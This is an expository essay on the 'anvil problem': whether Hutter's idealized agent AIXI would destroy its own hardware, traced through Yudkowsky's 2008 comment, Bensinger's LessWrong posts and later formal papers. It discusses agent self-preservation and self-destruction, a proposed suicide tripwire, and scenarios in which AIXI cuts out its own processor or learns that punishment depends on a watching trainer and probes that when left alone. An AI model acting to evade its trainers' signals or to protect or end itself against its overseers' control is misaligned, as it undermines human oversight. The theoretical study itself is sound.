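# The anvil problem: would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

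## What AIXI is and why it was said to drop an anvil on its own head

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and described it in a 2005 book. Nobody can build it, because no program can carry out the calculation it requires. Theorists use it to describe the best possible behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power.

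The anvil problem is an objection to that use. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, argued that an AIXI controlling a real body would eventually smash its own hardware, because its mathematics cannot represent that its computation depends on that hardware. Readers of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, debated this claim until about 2014, and AIXI theorists have since formalized parts of it. Much of the dispute is about what exactly AIXI's definition contains.

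### Solomonoff induction

AIXI learns by a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting the next item in any sequence. The method starts with every computer program that prints a string of symbols and gives each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output disagrees with them. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print each candidate next.

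Suppose the data so far are 1, 2, 4, 8. One program doubles the last number, so it outputs 16 next. Another prints the largest number of pieces of cake that 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 4 straight cuts can make, so it outputs 15 next. If the doubling program is 20 bits long and the cake program is 30, the doubling program starts with 1,024 times the weight. Considering only these two programs, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of 16. If the next number is 15, the doubling program's weight falls to zero.

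The method is guaranteed to make only a limited number of wrong predictions on any computable yes-or-no sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates this limit as a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. But no computer can run the method in full, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify all of them.

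### From prediction to action

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which only predicts, Hutter's agent also acts. At each step *t*, it outputs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a number between 0 and 1). The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

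AIXI's hypotheses are whole environments. Each takes a series of actions and gives probabilities for the percepts that come back. The hypothesis class, the set of environments to which AIXI gives any probability at all, contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, provided that no percept depends on actions still to come. (Strictly, those probabilities may add up to less than 1, which matters for whether AIXI can predict its own death.) AIXI blends all of these environments into one mixture:

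$$\xi(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{m} 2^{-K(m)} \, m(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions})$$

Here ξ, the Greek letter xi, is the mixture; *m* runs over every environment in the class; *m*(percepts | actions) is the probability that environment *m* gives to those percepts after those actions; and *K*(*m*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies *m*. A simple environment therefore starts with more weight than a complicated one, but every environment starts with some. AIXI learns by ordinary Bayesian updating, which raises or lowers each environment's weight according to the probability that environment gave to the percepts AIXI received.

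AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward under this mixture. For an action *a* at step *t*, after a history *h*, the expected reward is

$$V(h,a) = \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h,a)\,\frac{\gamma_t\, r + \Gamma_{t+1}\,\max_{a'} V(hae,a')}{\Gamma_t}$$

The sum runs over each percept *e* that might follow, and *r* is the reward in that percept. The term ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the probability the mixture assigns to *e* after its weights have been updated on the history. The discount γ (gamma) at *t* sets how much reward at that step counts, and capital Γ at *t* is the sum of the discounts from step *t* onward. Dividing by Γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The last term is the value of the best next action *a′* once *a* and *e* have been added to the history. AIXI calculates *V* for every available action and takes the action with the highest *V*.

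The problem starts with that last term. The formula values an action on the assumption that the agent will also take the best action at the next step, and at every step after that until the end of its horizon. In the formula, the environment only supplies percepts, so nothing that happens there can stop the agent from continuing to choose the best action.

### Why neither AIXI nor AIXItl can find itself among its hypotheses

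Hutter also defined AIXItl, a variant that a computer could in principle run. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* units of time per step (here *t* is a time limit, not the step number above). Each program recommends an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches for proofs that programs never overestimate their reward, and keeps only the programs for which it finds such a proof. Then, at every step, it runs all of those programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each step takes on the order of *t* times 2 to the power *l* units of time. For programs of 1,000 bits, that is more than 10 to the power 300 units, which makes AIXItl impossible to run in practice.

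Both agents lie outside their own hypothesis classes, for different reasons. AIXI is uncomputable, whereas a program can approximate the probabilities of any hypothesis in its class from below. If the class included an environment with a screen that always correctly showed AIXI's next action, one could run the program for that environment until the probability of some display passed one half. Since the correct display has probability 1, that display would be AIXI's next action. This would compute AIXI, which is impossible, so the class cannot include that environment. Leike and Hutter point out that the mixture ξ by itself can belong to the class. AIXI falls outside the class because it also maximises.

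AIXItl is computable, but each step takes about 2 to the power *l* times as much computation as it allows any candidate program, so no candidate can simulate it in full.

This exclusion means only that no evidence could lead AIXI to the exact hypothesis "the machine in this room computes AIXI". AIXI can still consider the hypothesis that a certain chip stops working when an anvil lands on it, since predicting that doesn't require simulating what the chip was calculating.

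### The comment of March 2008

The anvil entered the debate in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Qualitatively Confused* (2008), a short blog post about keeping belief apart from truth that doesn't mention AIXI. Sebastian Hagen commented that a person's probabilities depend partly on available computing time, and that with enough of it "we could build a working AI using AIXItl". Yudkowsky replied, under the heading "Threadjack", that people often say this but it isn't true. He predicted that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually let an anvil fall on themselves "just to see what happens".

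The post went up on 14 March 2008, and Joshua Fox dates the comment to 15 March in the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*. The exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias and moved to LessWrong after that site was created. Yudkowsky had been criticising AIXI since at least 2003, when he argued on a mailing list that its inability to reason about itself would hurt it in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

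The comment made two further points. Yudkowsky argued that anyone with enough computing power to build AIXItl could also build other programs of similar size, so the world would contain things AIXItl could not model. This persuaded Hagen to retract the remark. Hagen already knew of the anvil problem and had thought workarounds could manage it as long as nobody insisted on a self-improving machine. Much later, another commenter in the thread disputed Yudkowsky's argument on the ground that AIXI's environments can be probabilistic, so an approximation of AIXI can treat whatever is too complicated for it as partly random and still predict the rest. This method fits AIXI's definition, but how well such an agent would do remains an open question. Yudkowsky's other point, a complaint that AIXItl relies on a "magical" theorem-prover, has little to do with the anvil problem.

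The anvil passage itself runs together several claims that need different kinds of support.

Yudkowsky made the prediction because, he argued, the two agents cannot conceive of any outside event changing "the computational structure of their own operations". This describes the formalism accurately, since no environment can alter the maximisation in the formula for *V*. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) describes the arrangement as a Cartesian barrier, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, through which only sensory bits and action bits can pass. Fox likewise faults the assumption that the agent will go on choosing the best action up to its horizon, even when its implementation has predictably been destroyed.

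A commenter named Tom objected that a self-rewriting machine can do nothing a fixed machine cannot, since a fixed machine with a few extra bits of state to record which rules are in force can reproduce every step. Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that this was true but irrelevant. AIXI can have hypotheses about self-modifying machines in its environment, but the complaint was that it never treats its own calculation as part of that environment. In his next comment, Tom partly conceded this by allowing that AIXI could understand drugs, or hit itself with an anvil, so long as the final output of its calculation stayed the same.

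The definition of AIXI does not require losses to be recoverable, but some of the theorems about how well such agents perform do. Yudkowsky attributed the assumption to the mathematics of AIXI in general, writing that it assumes an environment in which, whatever you lose, "you get a chance to win it back later". For an optimal policy to exist, Leike and Hutter need only bounded rewards, discounts with a finite total, and finite sets of actions and percepts. The class of environments includes many where one bad move brings zero reward forever. Another reader in the thread also pointed out that AIXItl can be run where mistakes are permanent, but that the optimality results no longer apply.

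The remaining claim is the prediction that AIXI *will* drop the anvil. The phrase "just to see what happens" is misleading here because it suggests curiosity, which AIXI lacks. AIXI gets no bonus for learning something new, and it values information only for the extra reward it expects the information to bring. If anything, AIXI explores too little. Leike and Hutter note that acting on a universal prior does not produce enough exploration, and that other researchers have proposed adding a separate exploration component. Yudkowsky's own parenthesis is more careful than the famous phrase, and describes the agent as testing "some hypothesis which asserts it should be rewarding".

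Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left, all counting equally, and gets a reward of 0.6 per step if it leaves the anvil alone, for a total of 60. Let *p* be the probability it gives to environments in which dropping the anvil brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the reward after the drop is zero forever in all other environments, the expected total from dropping is 100 times *p*, so AIXI drops the anvil only if *p* is above 60 percent. If a failed drop instead loses only one step's reward, after which the 0.6 resumes, AIXI still gets 59.4 after a failure and drops the anvil once *p* passes about 1.5 percent. So AIXI would be quick to experiment with anvils if it gave most of its weight to environments where losses are recoverable, and very slow to do so if it gave most of its weight to environments where they are permanent.

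Yudkowsky's comment contains no argument about which of these AIXI would be. The class contains every computable environment, so dropping the anvil is rewarded in some of them, but their weight, though positive, may be too small to determine what AIXI does. The word "because" doesn't supply that argument either. An agent with no idea that its computation could stop might still avoid anvils if it expected low rewards afterwards, and one that understood its own circuits perfectly might drop an anvil if it expected a reward for doing so. As the later commenter in the *Qualitatively Confused* thread wrote, the lack of any guarantee that AIXI would come to guard its hardware "is not a proof that it will destroy itself".

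An early version of Fox's entry, quoting a 2012 book chapter by Roman Yampolskiy and Fox, makes the milder claim that AIXI "would not care if an anvil was about to drop". This is easier to believe than the claim that AIXI would drop an anvil on itself, but it also needs an argument about expected reward.

### Bensinger's posts

Rob Bensinger wrote the fuller argument in five LessWrong posts on what he and Yudkowsky called naturalized induction, the open problem of defining induction for a reasoner that treats its own computation as a process in the world. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* opened the series in December 2013 and introduced bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about how an agent's experiences correspond to physical states. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* followed on 25 January 2014, *Bridge Collapse* on 18 February, *Solomonoff Cartesianism* on 2 March and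 *The Problem with AIXI* on 18 March.

According to a note under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Yudkowsky wrote out his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger then structured the series of posts and wrote drafts, on which Yudkowsky and several others commented heavily. The stated aim was to write up open problems while using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible. The 2008 comment and the 2014 posts are therefore better read as two stages of one position than as conclusions two people reached independently. A reader who took part in the Facebook discussion said it has since been deleted, which leaves Bensinger's posts as the main record of the argument.

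## Can AIXI predict its own death?

Bensinger's first objection to AIXI is that it cannot expect to die. The fourth post in the series describes an AIXI that runs on a machine with unlimited computing power and earns rewards for scientific work. It does so well that its makers let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its head. Until then it has received a percept at every step, so nothing in its history looks like an ending. The dispute is about what an AIXI with only that history would expect to happen after the drop.

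### The cost of a HALT instruction

Bensinger assumed that every sequence in Solomonoff's standard hypothesis class is infinite. On that view, AIXI would compare different percepts that might follow the anvil, such as the laboratory, darkness or static, but would not consider the possibility of no percept.

The obvious fix is to allow programs with a HALT instruction, which ends the output, but Bensinger argues that AIXI would still not predict its own death. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so it might find a program that halts just after the anvil fills the webcam's view. However, any program that reproduces AIXI's data so far and then halts would be shorter without the HALT instruction and would reproduce the same data, so the version that continues starts with more weight. Updating cannot reverse this, because both versions have predicted every past percept equally well and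 AIXI will never observe the one event on which they differ. It therefore goes on expecting percepts after the anvil.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that just two programs fit AIXI's data. In one of them the drop kills AIXI, in the other AIXI survives, and the death program is *k* bits longer. The odds against death are then 2 to the power *k* to 1, so

$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1+2^{k}}$$

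Let leaving the anvil alone be worth 50 in total future reward, surviving the drop 60, and death 0.

| Extra bits *k* | Probability of death | Expected value of dropping | What AIXI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 | leaves the anvil alone |
| 2 | 20% | 48 | leaves the anvil alone |
| 3 | about 11% | about 53 | drops it |
| 10 | about 0.1% | about 59.9 | drops it |

AIXI drops the anvil once the probability it assigns to death falls below one in six, which happens if the program that predicts death is at least three bits longer than the one that predicts survival. Three bits is a tiny difference between programs that have to reproduce years of camera images. So if Bensinger is right that the death program is longer, almost any realistic difference in length would be enough for AIXI to drop the anvil.

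The 60 matters a great deal, though. If surviving the drop were worth 49, AIXI would leave the anvil alone however large *k* was.

The example also simplifies the comparison, because AIXI's prediction depends on the total weight of the programs on each side. Eight death programs, each three bits longer than a single survival program, would together match that program's weight.

### Bensinger's replies to three patches

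*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes adding a third symbol, 2, to the usual 0 and 1 to represent death. Bensinger replies that calling it death changes nothing, because AIXI would predict a 2 as it predicts any other symbol and then expect more 0s and 1s. Xia responds by deleting every hypothesis in which a 2 is followed by anything except another 2.

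This makes the symbol behave like death, but some program that prints the data so far and continues with 0s and 1s will still be shorter than any program that prints the same data and then 2s forever. Bensinger gives the same reply when Xia raises halting programs again. Bensinger argues that death could be the simplest hypothesis only if AIXI measured the simplicity of worlds in which processes like itself arise. AIXI instead measures the simplicity of a device that feeds it symbols.

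Xia's best suggestion is that AIXI can predict a permanent blank without ever having seen one. After seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff inductor should give a good deal of weight to the continuation 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Bensinger answers that by the time AIXI reaches the anvil, it has a complicated record instead of a simple countdown, and in that record every run of zeros has given way to a 1 and every punishment has stopped. Bensinger compares AIXI to someone who has had a morning of freakish burns and cuts from a toaster, and who would still not conclude that one more attempt at toast will end the universe.

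An AIXI that has studied its surroundings may have learned that its images come from a camera and that crushed cameras give no image. A program that contains those regularities predicts a black picture after the anvil drops, without any special instruction about endings. The toaster comparison doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that AIXI knows of no connection between the anvil and the source of its percepts. So the patch with the zeros is stronger than Bensinger allows, at least for predicting what AIXI will see, though it is less clear what reward AIXI will expect.

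One of three anonymous AIXI specialists whose comments Bensinger published similarly argued that receiving no more observations is not really different from receiving a fixed observation, such as "black", with a fixed reward, which might be neutral or the worst possible. These options are all computable, so AIXI considers them. This answers the objection that AIXI cannot represent anything like death, but it doesn't establish how much probability AIXI would give to something like death.

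### Whether survival is the simpler prediction

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a Bayesian statistician writing as Cyan doubted that survival programs are shorter. Cyan argued that as AIXI learns how the world works, it discards programs that break the laws of physics in general. A remaining program can predict that AIXI's experience continues after the smash only by making an exception to those laws for the hardware that runs AIXI. The exception takes extra bits, so the survival program is longer.

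Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every program AIXI gives weight to already singles out that piece of matter. Each program has to output AIXI's percepts, so one that simulates a whole universe must also specify where in that universe to read them. Cyan replied that this kind of specialness agrees with physics and AIXI can learn it from its data, whereas the kind needed for surviving the anvil is false.

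Such a program can be split into a simulation of physics and a rule for reading percepts out of it. Death programs and survival programs both need the reading rule, so itaibn0 is right that locating the hardware gives neither an advantage. Cyan is right that a program would need extra code to keep giving AIXI images of the laboratory after the camera is crushed. But the reading rule also has to do something when the hardware is in pieces, and neither itaibn0 nor Cyan says what.

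A different LessWrong commenter had described two possibilities. If the rule reads the electric field at certain points in space, it still gives a value after the capacitors at those points are gone. AIXI would then expect readings from the wreckage, including a reward that could be high or low. If the rule first locates AIXI's machine and then reads its input, there is nothing to read once the machine is gone. The commenter added that an AIXI with very low current rewards might expect to do better under whatever rule applies afterwards, and so favour its own destruction.

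None of the commenters worked out which rule is shorter. The answer may also depend on the programming language used to measure length, since specifying what happens when an input is missing can take little code in one language and a lot in another. In the example, *k* could be large, zero or negative.

### Programs that stop answering

A program that finds no machine to read from can run forever without printing anything. It can keep simulating the laboratory, with the smashed computer on the floor, while it searches endlessly for a working sensor.

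AIXI's hypothesis class has always contained programs that stop producing output. Cole Wyeth, an AIXI theorist, pointed this out in a comment posted years later on *The Problem with AIXI*. Wyeth wrote that even without halting machines, the standard AIXI considers histories that end, because some machines loop forever without further output, and that in some cases this could be the most plausible hypothesis. Bensinger's fourth post mentions such programs only in a footnote about making the probabilities add up to 1.

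This correction removes the first step of Bensinger's argument, since the standard class also includes data that ends. It also weakens Bensinger's reply to Cyan that a halting program represents the end of everything, not a world without AIXI. If a program loops without output, the world it simulates can continue after AIXI's percepts stop.

AIXI's designers could not exclude every program that might stop producing predictions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can determine which programs will always keep producing them. The mixture ξ is therefore a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may fall below 1. Suppose that after some action ξ gives probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest. The missing 0.2 is the weight ξ gives to no percept coming.

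Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed treating the missing part as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an environment ν (the Greek letter nu), a history *h* and an action *a*, they define the loss as

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over every possible percept *e*. The agent dies at a given step if the environment returns no percept. After the first step, its policy needs a new percept before it can choose again, so without one there is no next action. This is the only way an environment can cut off the endless series of best choices in the formula for *V*.

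Martin and colleagues compared this with a second definition, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same percept, whatever it does. They proved that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided that the reward in the death state is zero. For any environment with missing probability, they constructed a second environment by adding a percept with reward zero. This percept occurs with the missing probability and repeats forever once it has appeared. Because its reward is zero, it adds nothing to the expected reward, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

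The theorem makes the anonymous specialist's remark precise for a fixed reward of zero. It also means AIXI needs no symbol for death to avoid dying, because with rewards between 0 and 1, missing probability counts as the worst possible future.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, so it may have little to do with anvils. Another of Bensinger's anonymous specialists estimated that, before any evidence, AIXI's probability of dying at step *t* is about 2 to the minus *K*(*t*), where *K*(*t*) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number *t*. By that estimate, AIXI initially gives a higher probability to dying at step 1,048,576 than at most nearby steps, because that number is 2 to the power 20 and so has a short description. The specialist also conjectured, without proof, that suitable experience could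 push the probability of death arbitrarily close to 1.

### How the reward range changes the value of death

For most agents of this kind, adding the same constant to every reward does not change their behavior, because each policy gains or loses the same amount. This no longer holds when some probability is missing, because the missing part contributes zero whatever the other rewards are. Martin and colleagues studied the effect in an agent that already knows its true environment. The agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are never negative and some alternative has positive value. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

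A small environment from Wyeth and Hutter makes the reversal easy to calculate. At each step the agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but choosing 2 has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2 to the minus *t*. Always choosing 1 is worth 1 in total and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent always chooses 1. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3. The agent then always chooses 2, because an early end spares it further losses.

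Martin and colleagues suggested that designers might use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself, rather than improve itself further, once it became capable enough. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be a serious design problem.

A commenter in the LessWrong debate had considered almost the same case, with a reward of −0.999 and a lack of reward of −1, and reached the opposite conclusion. The commenter wrote that these values would make people imagine a tortured agent that longs for death instead of a greedy one that protects itself, though AIXI's mathematics would work as before. In the commenter's view, both pictures are wrong because the destruction of the machinery never happens in AIXI's model.

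Whether the commenter is right depends on how AIXI treats the missing probability. Solomonoff normalisation, roughly, ignores the programs that have stopped producing output and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The commenter is right about an AIXI with that change, because its data never end and shifting its rewards has no effect. The commenter is wrong about the standard AIXI, because an end to the data contributes zero, which is better than either −0.999 or −1. But the commenter is right that calling −1 a lack of reward doesn't make it represent death.

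Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing probability could instead represent complete ignorance about what comes next. They examine an agent that assumes the worst, meaning the lowest possible reward at every later step. When the rewards are non-negative and include zero, this gives the same values as the death reading. In the small environment, though, the lowest reward is 1, and always choosing 2 has a value of 4/3, which is higher than the value of playing safe. Subtracting 3 from the rewards also lowers the worst case, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. The switch from self-preservation to suicide therefore depends on reading the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that their alternative is correct either, and they note that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

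### What AIXI learns by surviving

If the missing probability does stand for death, AIXI will tend to underestimate its risk of dying. Martin and colleagues compared a risky environment with a safe version of it, in which the probabilities of the percepts keep the same ratios but always add up to 1. Each time AIXI survives a step, its odds for the risky environment over the safe one are multiplied by the chance of surviving that step in the risky environment. If the risk is 10 percent per step and AIXI starts with even odds, then after surviving 20 steps it gives the risky environment only about 11 percent of their combined probability, even if that environment is the real one.

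Martin and colleagues proved that, along the sequence of actions AIXI actually takes, its estimated probability of death tends to zero as it survives, whether or not the environment is safe. Only AIXI's own death could shift the estimate the other way, and AIXI can learn nothing from that.

AIXI's growing confidence that it will survive doesn't extend to actions it has never tried. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, because the hypotheses that the jump is fatal and that it is harmless predict the same percepts for the safe action. It can become certain that it will live forever and still believe that jumping would kill it.

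An anvil that AIXI has never dropped is like the cliff. Bensinger was right that AIXI's past percepts cannot favour a program in which the drop is fatal over a rival that agrees with it about everything else. But they cannot favour the rival either, so the odds between the two stay the same as in the prior. Bensinger argued that the prior must favour survival because a HALT instruction makes a program longer, but a program that loops silently doesn't need one. The rival may even be the longer program, since it has to specify what AIXI would perceive after the drop. AIXI's estimate can still change if the rival makes a wrong prediction about something else, such as what AIXI will see after minor damage to its camera.

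## Can AIXI learn to protect its hardware?

Engineers could arrange for AIXI to suffer minor damage before it can do anything worse. They could also punish it for recklessness, or let it study the machine it runs on. Several people in the LessWrong debate thought that an AIXI prepared this way would not drop an anvil on its hardware.

### The laptop argument

A reader of *Building Phenomenological Bridges* imagined AIXI running on a laptop that it can see and touch and that has unlimited computing power. AIXI flips a bit in the laptop's memory and sees blue. After enough experiments like this, it works out that its experiences depend on the laptop, so it keeps heavy objects away.

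Bensinger replied that AIXI cannot form the thought "this laptop is me", because its hypotheses are only programs that output percepts. The reader answered that AIXI doesn't need that thought, because it could find the part of the memory that holds its reward, infer that breaking that part would end the rewards, and so protect the whole laptop.

This is a good argument for protecting the reward circuit, but another commenter explained why it may not extend to the processor. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only what follows from them. In a detailed model of the laptop, the circuits that send actions to the motors and deliver rewards therefore have a function, but the circuits that calculate the actions have none. To AIXI, they would look like useless parts that share a power supply with the parts it needs, give off heat and might cause a short circuit. The commenter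 expected AIXI to carefully cut out the processor rather than drop an anvil on the whole machine.

More knowledge makes this danger worse. If AIXI knows only that the laptop is a box that needs power, it will protect the whole box. Once AIXI understands the box well enough to tell its parts apart, it starts to remove them.

A commenter named V_V replied that no program can predict its own output without computing it, so a computable agent has to treat part of itself as a black box, and that a sensible agent leaves alone the parts of itself it doesn't understand. But the agent would first have to know which parts were its own. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, V_V also pointed out that AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs that ignore AIXI's actions from some step onward and instead take actions from a subroutine in the simulated world, which V_V called AGENT. In those programs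 the processor computes the actions, so damaging it reduces reward.

However, AGENT can only approximate AIXI, which is uncomputable. Suppose AGENT matches AIXI's choice with 99 percent probability at each step, and the camera shows what the body did. After 1,000 steps without a mismatch, the AGENT program's weight has fallen by a factor of about 23,000 relative to that of a program that simply reads the actions AIXI supplies. So AIXI can consider V_V's hypothesis, but ordinary experience counts against it.

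Another commenter, dankane, thought AIXI could learn to protect its hardware by experimenting. If it noticed a computer whose outputs always matched its own, it could alter that computer slightly when little was at stake and see what happened. Bensinger agreed that this was plausible, but expected AIXI to treat the computer as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and not as something whose destruction could end its own inputs and outputs. Dankane thought AIXI would still expect to lose its influence over what it perceives if the computer were destroyed, which would be reason enough to be careful. Dankane is right if AIXI can tell that the alteration changed its actions.

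### Xia's training proposal

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia also proposes a long period of supervised training. A human watches AIXI and uses reward and punishment buttons to lower its reward a little as it lifts an anvil above its head, and to raise it as it moves away from the rim of a volcano. A scanner gives AIXI the state of its transistors as an extra sense. Engineers also make barely safe changes to the hardware, such as slowing its right arm by holding a magnet to a fuse. AIXI is extremely good at generalizing, so it should recognize a new danger after training on eight others.

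Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn only what its trainers consider deadly. If a hazard were so exotic that AIXI expected the trainers to overlook it, AIXI would expect no punishment for approaching it and would have no reason to keep away.

Small punishments also lead AIXI to underestimate permanent loss. An AIXI that has only known brief punishments may suspect a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and jump to find out. As in the earlier example with 100 steps left, AIXI gambles far more readily if it expects to lose only one step's reward when it fails. Xia suggests punishments that rise steeply toward the edge of the cliff. Bensinger replies that AIXI might have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and that fear of this punishment might then dominate everything it did.

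AIXI would also notice that a hand moves toward the button before each punishment. It would suspect that without the hand there would be no punishment. If its trainers left it alone near a cliff, it could test this suspicion and confirm it.

Xia's most drastic idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to go back there if it loses its body. Bensinger objects that AIXI might also become afraid of harmless things, or might test the belief and discover that the hell had nothing to do with anvils.

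These objections work well against the buttons but less well against the magnet. When the magnet slows AIXI's arm, AIXI does its work badly and earns less, even with nobody in the room. Damage of this kind can also teach AIXI about permanent loss. The commenter itaibn0 imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share their data. Each time a machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act there. From this, it should be able to work out what losing all of them would mean.

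The commenter matheist suggested letting several copies of AIXItl watch one another through cameras and read one another's percepts. If an anvil fell on one copy, the others would read garbage from it and might conclude that anvils would do the same to them. Another commenter objected that the survivors' own percepts would continue, so they would only have seen one more event in the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a further obstacle for AIXI itself, which is that an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside the first one's hypothesis class. AIXI could still learn that machines of a certain kind stop working under anvils, but it has no reason to apply this to the calculation of its own actions.

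Bensinger's objection about memory applies to the magnet as well as the buttons. Engineers can let AIXI tamper with its recent memories and punish it for doing so, but it won't learn much if the tampering makes it forget what it did.

### Missing data or a biased prior

V_V thought the problem had little to do with self-models, because any agent that learns by trial and error can destroy itself in a non-ergodic environment, where some mistakes can't be undone. V_V compared a learner with no prior knowledge to a baby with a loaded gun, and noted that proofs about such learners often exclude this danger by assumption. The remedy is to give the agent an accurate model of the world, or to keep it from unsafe actions until it has built one. It could then infer that certain actions would permanently cut off its rewards, without ever having experienced such a loss.

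*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result that supports V_V. It applies to agents guaranteed, in every computable environment, to do as well in the long run as any agent could from the same position. Unless the true environment offers some way to get nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. "Incapacitated" means that it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself, which for a capable agent in the real world would be a severe loss of ability.

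The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it gave up on one after a certain number of attempts. Some computable environment looks exactly the same up to that point, but one more attempt there brings maximal reward forever. The agent would fall short of the best possible result in that environment, which the guarantee rules out. So if each attempt at something dangerous has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will. This argument applies regardless of what the agent knows about itself.

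The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a one-half chance that it will never give a reward. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the second button once at the start, and going back to the first if it fails, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying.

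One of the anonymous specialists called AIXI's lack of a guarantee a blessing for its trainers, because they could keep it away from dangerous experiments until it settled on a view of the world that it no longer thought worth testing. The specialist added that this might be very hard to sustain over long periods. It still partly answers the worry about AIXI encountering cliffs unsupervised, because AIXI would test its suspicion only if the expected gain were worth the risk.

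Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring to it. Xia's trainers have to recognize a danger before they can punish AIXI for approaching it, but a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions without recognizing the danger, because the series is too complicated and unfamiliar for the mentor to try. The mentor's caution protects Mentee only while it explores, since Mentee chooses its own actions the rest of the time.

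A commenter named Peterdjones argued that a suicidal AIXI would only waste money and that some rate of self-harm was acceptable. Bensinger replied that it matters why the harm happens. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, which is an error from missing data. A Cartesian agent might do it because of its starting assumptions, which is an error from a biased prior. No agent can have all the data, so it would be unfair to blame AIXI for the first kind of error. But AIXI is supposed to be free of the second kind, and Bensinger argued that it isn't.

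The distinction is a good one and suggests a test. Harmless experience should correct an error that comes from missing data, but may not correct one that comes from the prior. Bensinger accepted something close to this. When Cyan remarked that small children would maim themselves without their parents, Bensinger replied that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, "the criticism of AIXI I've been making is very wrong". By this test, a cliff looks like a problem of missing data, while cutting away the processor looks like a problem with the prior, since learning more about the laptop made AIXI more likely to do it.

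### Hutter's view, and pain

Wyeth discussed the anvil problem with Hutter and later summarized Hutter's view, cautioning that the summary was rough. Hutter thinks the problem won't matter in practice. People long believed they had souls separate from their bodies, and they mostly got along fine. AIXI can also build a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera, much as people see their hands when they write. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth added that this model would cover AIXI's hardware except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. The commenter on the laptop argument expected AIXI to remove that part.

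LessWrong readers objected that belief in souls was harmless because pain and instinct kept believers from hurting themselves. People who cannot feel pain do injure themselves badly. Some blind themselves by poking their eyes, or walk on damaged feet until they need an amputation. One reader added that suicide had once looked to Christians like a shortcut to heaven, and that the church had to declare it a sin. V_V had argued, on the other side, that religious people don't act as if death were an improvement, whatever they say about the afterlife, because they wear helmets and go to hospital.

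Wyeth replied that engineers could give AIXI pain too, by fitting its body with sensors that lower its reward when they detect damage. AIXI wouldn't need to know what its body was beforehand, because it would learn what caused the signals after receiving them. Wyeth also thought a sufficiently intelligent agent could manage without pain once it knew enough about the world, though its engineers would have to protect it until then.

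The example of souls shows that a creature can be wrong about its own mind and still look after its body. But that creature could feel pain, so we can't tell from the example whether AIXI's reasoning would be enough without pain. Pain sensors would also have to cover the processor, because otherwise AIXI could remove it without feeling anything.

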